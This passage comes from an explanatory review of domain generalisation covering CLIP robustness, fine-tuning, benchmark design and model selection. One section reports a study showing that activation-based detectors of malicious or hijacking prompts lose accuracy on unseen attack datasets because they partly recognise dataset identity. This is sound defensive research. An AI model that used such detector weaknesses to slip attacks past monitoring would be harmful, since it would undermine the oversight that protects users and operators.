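which together contain every input. For addition, $\mathcal{X}_n$ could contain all sums of up to $n$ digits. At level $n$ the learner receives the correct label, without noise, for every input in $\mathcal{X}_n$. Success means exact identification: from some level onwards, the learner must always output a rule that is correct on every input, including all those at later levels.

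Whether a learner can succeed depends on the class of candidate rules and the strength of the guarantee required. If the required level may depend on the true rule, success is possible exactly when the class is countable, meaning its rules can be listed. The class of all computer programs is countable. The learner outputs the first rule on the list that fits the data so far. Each wrong rule listed before the true one eventually conflicts with the data, and the learner discards it.

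This guarantee does not include a way to know when the learner has succeeded. Suppose the candidate rules are "always no" and, for each whole number, "yes for this number only". A learner that starts with "always no" makes at most one mistake. If "always no" is the true rule, the learner is right from the start, but the user can never confirm this, because any number not yet checked could be the exception.

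A single level is enough for every rule in the class if and only if the class is finite. For automata with at most $q$ states, all examples up to length $2q-2$ are enough. An automaton that checks sums from right to left needs three states: no carry, carry, and error found. All correctly labelled examples of up to four digits, including wrong sums, therefore distinguish it from every other automaton with at most three states. A machine that works up to ten digits and then rejects everything needs extra states to count the digits, so the limit on states rules it out. With a limit of 100 states, the required length is 198 digits.

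Ordinary transformers have no such limit, and the known results for them are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite work on C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. No algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program in the full language, and even in a restricted version the required length grows exponentially with program size.

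These guarantees each apply to one fixed hierarchy. Yang and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many inputs and at least three candidate rules, no number of levels is enough for every hierarchy. With yes-or-no labels, at least two of any three rules agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A hierarchy can start with any number of those inputs. For example, "yes for every number" and "yes for even numbers" are indistinguishable for a million levels if the hierarchy starts with a million even numbers. Grue works the same way, with all the inputs before 2030 coming first. A guarantee for longer sums therefore does not extend to problems that need more steps of reasoning, even for the same model.

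The problem remains even if we accept a small error and sample the training inputs at random. If the class of rules is finite and every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, enough examples give any desired accuracy in the test domain. But if some inputs can never appear, the learner may fail even with infinitely many different training inputs. For example, more even numbers would not help it choose between "every number" and "even numbers", but a single odd number would. Yang and colleagues consider any class of at least three rules and any test distribution that covers all inputs. They construct a training distribution under which every learner, with any number of examples, has an error above some fixed level at least half the time for some true rule.

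## Broadening the training data through pretraining

The main alternative to the specialised methods is to widen the training data. Developers first train a model on data so varied that a new domain probably resembles something in it, so they don't have to assume how that domain will differ. This first stage is called pretraining, and later training on a specific task is called fine-tuning. CLIP, the image-and-text model from the earlier tests on backgrounds, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It can classify a picture without fine-tuning ("zero-shot") by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cow".

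### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate in a familiar domain is usually more accurate in new ones too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use a measure called effective robustness. They take many models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fit a function $\beta$ that predicts accuracy in a new domain from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of another model $f$ is its accuracy above that prediction:

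$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

On ImageNet-V2, a later test set built in much the same way as ImageNet, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP loses about 6. An ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet will therefore score about 63% on ImageNet-V2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score will score about 69%. This 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy exceeds the prediction for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score. Positive effective robustness does not prove that a model can handle unfamiliar data, because a model trained on sketches will also beat the prediction for sketches.

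Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage: the size of its training set, the kind of pictures in it, captions in training, captions in testing, and the loss function. For 463,622 ImageNet photographs, they recovered the original text from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model to match the pictures with their text and another to predict class labels from the same pictures. Training with the text did not increase effective robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a data set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against size as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more diverse training pictures.

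### Removing near-duplicates and whole styles

That mix may have included the test domains. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. The ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on pruned data in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed about 8 million of 201 million pictures and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP's effective robustness was still about 31 points.

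The pruned data still contained many sketches of other things. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that distinguish natural images, mainly photographs, from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They then used the classifiers to select 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on them from scratch. The table compares this model with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions.

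| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Most of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore came from renditions in its training data. More natural images did not close the gap. At every training set size from 4 to 57 million images, the model trained without renditions was only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random sample. The model still learned something useful about renditions from natural images. Its 17.8% accuracy is well above chance, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests.

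These experiments left open whether other unusual styles in the training data can make up for a missing one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained small CLIP models on controlled data mixtures of similar size and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025).

| Training data in addition to natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
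|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some other answer options | 19.2% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of some other answer options | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of classes that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the lowest-diversity model and the one that had seen sketches of the test classes. Adding sketches of some of the other answer options did not help, probably because the model learned to assign every sketch to one of those classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes did not create this shortcut and helped considerably. A developer who adds a new domain should therefore avoid including only a few of the possible answers in it.

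All the mixtures, however varied, failed on very simple doodles, which share few internal features with other pictures. Kempf and colleagues also found that more varied data made ordinary classifiers more robust, but still less robust than CLIP, so the training method may matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

### Building a harder test

Broad pretraining makes it hard to say what counts as a new domain. *OODBench* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data as ill-defined for large vision-language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail when users' goals or a task's hidden assumptions change.

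*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores how unfamiliar each domain in the standard domain-generalisation benchmarks is to a network trained on another. The network is designed to become less certain as inputs get further from its training data. Domains from the same benchmark clustered closely together. Combined with CLIP's high zero-shot accuracy, this suggests that the benchmarks are too easy, though it does not prove that CLIP trained on them.

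For a harder test, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other data sets, ranked by their distance from ImageNet, which is the average of two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the pictures are. The other is the probability CLIP gives to class names used only in the new data set when it chooses among the names from both sets. Data sets with a higher combined score gained less from fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was only −0.10 for the picture score alone, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from new classes, whereas most domain-generalisation problems keep the classes fixed.

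They also tried to make CLIP forget some domains. They used domain-adversarial training to make its features for DomainNet, a benchmark with six styles of picture, indistinguishable from its features for random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only fell from 32.3% to 30.7%, so the model had evidently not forgotten sketches in general. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the resulting model is a rough substitute for one never trained on the style.

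### What more data is worth

Medical data give a practical measure of what extra domains are worth. Burger and colleagues trained a model called ICareFM on 650,000 intensive-care stays from the United States, Europe and China. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, they report that it outperformed conventional models and could make predictions in unseen hospitals. According to Londschien and colleagues, they also found a "square-root" scaling law, under which quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If $N$ external patients are worth $n$ local ones, then

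$$n\approx c\sqrt N,$$

where $c$ depends on the hospital and the task.

If 100,000 external patients are worth 1,000 local ones, then 400,000 are worth 2,000 and 1.6 million are worth 4,000. The number of external patients needed to match one local patient therefore rises from 100 to 400. External data can still be the better choice, since a new hospital may have no labelled patients. At the children's hospital in the earlier study, external data were worth only about 100 local patients. If the law held there, 16 times as much external data would be worth 400. But the law describes an average trend, and data from more adult patients may do little to improve a model for children.

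Larger data sets can even make predictions worse under a shift. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight tasks, such as predicting flight delays in later years, with up to about ten million examples. More data usually improved predictions on both familiar and shifted data. But on several tasks, adding data beyond about a million examples improved neural networks' predictions on familiar data while worsening them on shifted data. This happened when the researchers tuned the networks on familiar data. When they used data closer to the test conditions for tuning, performance on shifted data generally stayed stable or improved. More examples from the same years make a model fit those years better, including patterns that do not hold in later years.

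### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues, as cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost continuously as fine-tuning proceeds. The fine-tuning data come from a narrower range of domains, so training on them can improve performance in those domains while damaging features that matter elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) attributes the loss of robustness to this damage and proposes a penalty that protects the pretrained features.

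A simpler remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which applies it to a model for finding fashion products, gives the formula

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},$$

where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1.

In the lung example, suppose that pretraining on many hospitals has produced the rule $\hat Y=X_1$, which uses only dust exposure. Fine-tuning at a hospital with a normal scanner then changes it to $\tfrac1{11}X_1+\tfrac{10}{11}X_2$, which relies mainly on the scan score. Averaging the coefficients gives these mean squared errors:

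| $\alpha$ | Error with a normal scanner | Error with a reversed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 29.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.91 | 70.3 |

With $\alpha=0.5$, the rule keeps 75% of the improvement at the normal scanner and only a third of the damage at the reversed one. This works because the squared error of a linear rule is a bowl-shaped function of its coefficients, so the error halfway between two rules is never above the average of their errors. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, but *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) notes that early work on weight averaging improved accuracy in both familiar and new domains. It reports further gains from combining averaging with a penalty on changes in the function the network computes.

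*TRACER* (2026) lists other approaches, including penalising the distance from the original weights and training the new model to match the old model's predictions. All of these assume that the pretrained model already works well in the new domain. The standard test favours them because it fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and evaluates it on ImageNet-Sketch and similar sets, and CLIP's pretraining data contained many similar pictures. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* gains a further advantage by selecting $\alpha$ on the evaluation benchmarks. It describes this as standard practice, but someone facing an unseen domain has no such data.

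Son and colleagues found that, on the hardest of the 33 data sets, every method that retrained all of CLIP did worse than the unchanged model. Methods that trained only a small added part gained one or two points. After the attempt to make CLIP forget DomainNet, even these methods did worse on the more distant data sets. The unchanged model is therefore an important baseline when the domain is unfamiliar and there are no labels from it.

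### The dispute over scale

The argument for scale is that enough training data would cover every correlation in every kind of domain, so a model would not need a separate principle of invariance. Supporters can point to results such as those in *SWAM* (2026), where a robot-control model was first trained on a large collection of video and robot recordings. Its success rate on hard tasks was 59.60%, compared with 34.56% without this stage, and in real-world tests the model without it never succeeded. However, the experiment varied the hours of training on a fixed collection, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the variety of the data.

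Training by maximum likelihood rewards a language model for giving high probability to the text it sees. Lopez-Paz objects that this makes frequent statements probable whether or not they are true. If the training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the model should learn to continue the sentence with "Berlin". People would instead check whether encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers agree. Lopez-Paz concludes that invariance across settings is a better sign of truth than frequency.

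The lung example supports part of each argument. Suppose 10% of the training patients come from hospitals with a reversed scanner and the rest from hospitals with a normal one. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives coefficients of 0.56 on dust and 0.55 on the scan score. The error at a reversed scanner falls from 70.3 to 34, so a little variety helps a lot. But the error is still far above the dust-only rule's 10, because most of the training patients come from hospitals with a normal scanner. With equal numbers of patients from each type of hospital, ordinary regression would find the dust-only rule on its own.

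A large language model is more flexible than this regression. It can learn that Berlin appears in propaganda and Paris in encyclopedias, and predict each in the right context. But when a question comes without a source, it is unclear which answer the model should give. Lopez-Paz suggests asking the model to answer from several perspectives and keeping only what the answers share, or declining to answer if they share nothing. He has not tested this proposal with experiments, and he acknowledges that one model's perspectives are not independent sources, so an error found throughout the training text would remain in the shared answer.

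Lopez-Paz also concedes that there was limited evidence that invariant risk minimisation outperforms ordinary training, and that large text collections probably contain many clues about stable mechanisms. He quotes Pearl, who had proved that observational data alone cannot answer causal questions but reconsidered after seeing GPT-3.5, because the training text may itself state the causal facts. Lopez-Paz's main reply to the case for scale is that the world keeps producing new settings, so models will always face some data unlike their training data. This is a good reason to doubt that training data can ever cover every setting, but it does not show that invariance methods would do better in the new ones.

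An experiment could separate the two views by extending the work of Kempf and colleagues. It would keep one style out of pretraining, add more and more other styles, and compare the resulting models with one that had seen the missing style. Variety alone would be enough if the gap shrank towards zero, but not if it levelled off above zero. For language models, researchers could plant a false statement many times in one source and the true version a few times in each of many independent sources. Lopez-Paz's argument implies that models will repeat the false statement however large they are, while the case for scale implies that larger models trained on broader text will learn which sources are reliable.

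Another useful comparison would give an invariance method and ordinary training the same pretrained model and extra data. Son and colleagues came close to this with the version of CLIP that had partly forgotten DomainNet. Their method trains separate outputs for class and style and penalises any correlation between them, using 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet gave an average accuracy of 43.6% on the 33 data sets. Adding the 595,000 captioned pictures raised this to 49.0%, using their method instead raised it to 48.6%, and doing both raised it to 52.1%. With the captioned and generated pictures but no penalty, accuracy was 49.1%, so the generated pictures alone do not explain the method's gain.

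## Selecting a model and testing it on unseen domains

Researchers can estimate how a model will do in new domains by holding out some of the domains they already have. With data from six hospitals, for example, they can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. A random split of the pooled patients would show only how well the model works for new patients at the same six hospitals.

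The test hospital must also not influence any earlier decision, including the choice of settings such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weight of an invariance penalty. A developer who picks the values that score best at the test hospital has in effect used it for training. The safe procedure uses an outer loop that sets aside each of the six hospitals in turn, and an inner loop that chooses the settings using only the other five, for example by holding out each of them in turn. With 20 candidate combinations of settings, this takes 6 × 5 × 20 = 600 training runs per method, plus six final ones. Choosing the settings on a random fifth of the patients from the five training hospitals reduces the 600 runs to 120.

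Researchers should try the same number of settings for every method so that the comparison is fair. Suppose a new method and ERM are equally good, and test scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the new method, reports the best test score and runs ERM once will, on average, find the new method ahead by about 1.9 points.

A comparison's uncertainty depends mainly on the number of test domains. Suppose the new method's accuracy minus ERM's is 3, 2, −1, 4, 0 and −2 points at the six hospitals. The average gain is 1 point, but its standard error is also about 1 point, so the gain could easily be due to chance, even if each hospital supplied 10,000 patients. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the six models share most of their training data.

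### Three rules for choosing the settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain-generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them is a learning problem too, and it requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. To compare methods fairly they built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets that include PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, which consists of wildlife-camera pictures. They tested three selection rules:

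- Training-domain validation sets aside part of the data from each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on all these parts together. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the training and test domains come from one meta-distribution.
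- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the settings that do best on a sample from the test domain. It is not a valid way to compare methods for unseen domains, but it shows whether good settings were among the candidates.

Leave-one-domain-out selection imitates the real task by validating each trial model on a domain it hasn't seen, but the trial models train on fewer domains than the final one. In a dataset with three domains, one is the test domain and another is held out for validation. Each trial model then trains on a single domain, so an invariance method has no other domain to compare it with.

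Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran each of nine methods with 20 random settings per test domain. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
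| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

The ranking of the nine methods depends on the selection rule. Switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection moves IRM from eighth to second and ERM from third to sixth. Almost all of this change comes from Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 70.2% and ERM 58.5% under oracle selection. Averaged over the other six datasets, ERM scores higher than both IRM and MMD under all three rules.

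The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, the nine methods scored between 46.1% and 49.3% under training-domain validation, while switching to oracle selection raised ERM's score from 47.2% to 52.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images for choosing settings and for scoring, so the 20 settings tried did include better ones, but selecting by accuracy in the training domains missed them.

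Information about the test domain can still reach a model evaluated with DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the task definition has no rule about pretrained weights, which may have been learned from images like those in the test domain.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

DomainBed became known mainly for finding that no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of its selection rules. ERM also beat the best earlier published results, scoring 85.7% on PACS (previously 84.5%) and 67.5% on Office-Home (previously 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and added that other methods might improve on ERM if given the same advantages. Their results showed that earlier papers had compared new methods with weak baselines.

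In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as tumour slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different regions and online comments about different demographic groups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites WILDS and DomainBed among the studies that suggest no specialised method consistently outperforms ERM.

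Recent papers report larger gains, but much of the improvement can come from the network. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9% accuracy on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ERM. That ERM figure is for a ResNet-50, but the new method uses DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with which ERM scores 86.2%. The method adds six small networks, called experts, and a router that weights the experts for each picture. This architecture scores 89.1% without matching features across domains. The transformer therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 7.1 points, the experts for 2.9, and the new idea, matching features only between the domains that an expert serves, for 1.8. Matching them across all domains lowered accuracy to 87.1%.

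The 1.8 points are still a fair gain over a well-matched control, and runs varied by much less than that. But DomainBed's ERM scored 85.7% on PACS with the same type of network and selection rule, 1.9 points above the new study's ERM, so two versions of one baseline differ by as much as the new idea adds. The transformer is also not always better. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 42.0% with DeiT-S and 47.2% with ResNet-50, and the full method scored 49.3%, slightly below the 49.5% of a competing method that used ResNet-50.

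In some areas specialised methods do beat ERM under equal conditions. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods, training 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and used training-domain validation throughout. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements, which is true of sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. But the improvement was much larger in diagnosing faults in electric motors, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

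Rankings changed from task to task. MBCD had the highest accuracy at recognising kitchen activities from video and motion (67.2%, compared with 62.9% for ERM) but the lowest at diagnosing motor faults, below ERM. But three of the eight methods had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains. The most accurate of the three, MOOSA, gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points. Eight of the ten comparisons reuse the same two datasets with different inputs, so they are not independent, but the gains are too consistent to call marginal. They are not evidence for invariance, because MOOSA also trains the network on additional puzzles, such as reconstructing one type of input from another, which may simply produce better features.

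The standard remedies did much worse in a test on malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets to train and test simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The classifiers had to detect prompts meant to misuse or hijack the model. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets.

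One likely reason is the way the data were collected. After merging two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Seven remedies, including domain-adversarial training, reweighting and class balancing, changed the results on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. These appear to be changes in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the gap in AUC, and the largest improvement came from a different language model. Even so, the remedies probably did not close the gap, because the gap in accuracy on six datasets was between 1.2 and 25.4 points.

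In the worst remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies the dataset evidently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting the first also damages the second.

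Fomin's study also shows that the choice of what to hold out can strongly affect measured accuracy. Two of the datasets contained direct requests for harmful content. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing from training. A developer who expects new kinds of attack should therefore hold out whole kinds of attack.

### Accuracy on the line

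ERM's good results fit a broader pattern. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of familiar and new domains and found that the models with higher accuracy in the familiar domain usually had higher accuracy in the new one too. They called this accuracy on the line. As Salaudeen and colleagues state the definition, every model $f$ must satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

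for the same number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a score on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If $a=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, a model with 84% accuracy in the familiar domain has 69% in the new one, and a model with 98% has 84%.

Many researchers infer from this pattern that spurious features rarely matter in practice. If models differed mainly in how much they used such features, the most accurate models in the familiar domain would be the least accurate in the new one, and the line would slope downwards. Since it usually slopes upwards, these researchers advise building the most accurate model possible for the training domains. Nastl and Hardt's results on tabular data also support this advice, since models that used all features were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains.

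The inference requires a test domain in which using the spurious feature gives a larger error than ignoring it. In the lung example, the rule that relies on the scan score has an error of 0.91 with a normal scanner, compared with 10 for the rule that uses only dust exposure. Suppose the test hospital has a normal but noisier scanner, with noise variance $v$ instead of 1. The error of the scan-based rule is then $(10+100v)/121$. With $v=5$ it is 4.2, so the scan-based rule still has the lower error and accuracy stays on the line. The scan-based rule does worse only if $v$ exceeds 12 or the scanner reverses the score. Results from a hospital with $v=5$ therefore give no information about what would happen at a hospital with a reversed scanner.

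In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalise this point. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the relation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse or become much noisier in the test domain. Salaudeen and colleagues still found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, and conclude that these datasets are probably unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious features. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

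This argument goes too far if every benchmark with an upward line counts as misspecified, because then no benchmark could show that spurious features are harmless. A dataset of this kind is still useful for measuring how well models do under the shift it contains. If new hospitals really differ from old ones only in having somewhat noisier scanners, the scan-based rule is the right choice. But the dataset cannot show that a model has stopped using the shortcut, or that it would still do well if the shortcut's correlation with the label reversed.

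### Reversals hidden in an average

Even when models that are more accurate in the familiar domain are also more accurate on a whole test set from an unseen domain ("accuracy on the line"), the relation may be reversed for part of that set. Suppose 70% of the test pictures show animals in daylight and 30% show them at night. If model B is more accurate than model A in the familiar domain, it may also be more accurate on the test set as a whole but less accurate on one of these two groups.

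| | Daylight (70%) | Night (30%) | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Model B | 85% | 35% | 70% |

B is still more accurate than A across the whole test set from the new domain, but it is 15 points worse at night. The average doesn't show this because daylight pictures are more common. In a place where 60% of the pictures are taken at night, A's accuracy would be 58% and B's 55%.

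Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models, record which test examples each one classifies correctly, and look for the set $s$ of $S$ examples that solves

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{s}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |s|=S.$$

The correlation is computed across models, after the same conversion with $\Phi^{-1}$. Trying every subset is impossible, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They then check the result on models not used in the search.

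On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 across the whole test location but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000 pictures, about 16% of them. The selected pictures include partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training data, with animals photographed by day in the centre of the frame. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3.

| Test set | Size | Share with a reversed relation |
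|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (one location) | 6,122 | 25% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 30% |
| WILDS tumour slides (two hospitals) | 129,838 and 146,722 | 25% and 40% |
| WILDS online comments | 52,823 | 50% |
| Chest X-rays (one hospital system) | 71,433 | 75% |

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so these figures need controls. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. Among the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. The small subset for PACS also suggests the search does not succeed on every dataset. But the check with new models used the same pictures, so a fresh sample from the same location might still show a weaker reversal.

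The method also doesn't identify why models do poorly on a subset. On the X-rays, models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs). A hospital would know from this which patients to look at, but not which feature misleads the models. Finding the subset requires labelled examples from the new domain and many trained models. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that an organisation that finds a subset on which its model does poorly can use it to improve the model for its own setting.

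### The effect of wrong labels

Noisy training labels can make accuracy in a new domain fall as accuracy in the familiar one rises, across the whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the type of object, then tested them on images without this artificial link. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in the familiar domain were also more accurate in the new one. When they gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption and trained the networks until they fitted every label, the relation reversed. Networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early, still showed a positive but weaker relation. On coloured digits, the relation was positive at a low level of label noise and negative at a high level.

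Genuine features cannot predict a wrong label, so to fit a picture of a bridge labelled "airport", a network has to use irrelevant details of that picture. Fitting many wrong labels leaves it with small weights on many irrelevant features. Suppose 1,000 such features each have a weight of 0.01. In the familiar domain they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so their effects mostly cancel and change the network's score by about 0.3. If a new domain moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up to 5, which can overturn a confident and correct decision.

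Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. Their proof assumes that the shift works against the learned weights on average, which will not be true of every new domain. In their simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy in the training domain but lowered it in the new one, because the larger set also contained more wrong labels to fit. Their satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful dataset would contain, so it shows that the reversal can happen, but not how common it is. Someone who suspects noisy labels can use a held-out domain to compare a fully trained model with one stopped early.

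### When benchmarks disagree

A method that does best on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares the published worst-group accuracy of 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, which contains pictures of objects in different contexts. Across all the methods, results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

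Averaging over such benchmarks makes little sense if they measure different things. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious features. ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem must rank the methods similarly. To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they train one model with ERM and another that gives more weight to small groups, and compute

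$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the use of the spurious feature helps the worst group a lot. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is hard for reasons other than the spurious feature and may explain the disagreement. The ImageNetBG benchmark failed all three requirements. ERM's accuracy on it hardly differed between groups, so a better method had no weak group to improve.

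For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. In their test of three strategies, this one was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, but the gains were mostly small, and on one dataset it lost 7.7 points. Its average over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using the method with the best average on the valid benchmarks. That method simply resamples the data so that all groups are equally common, which makes it a sensible one to try first when group labels are available.

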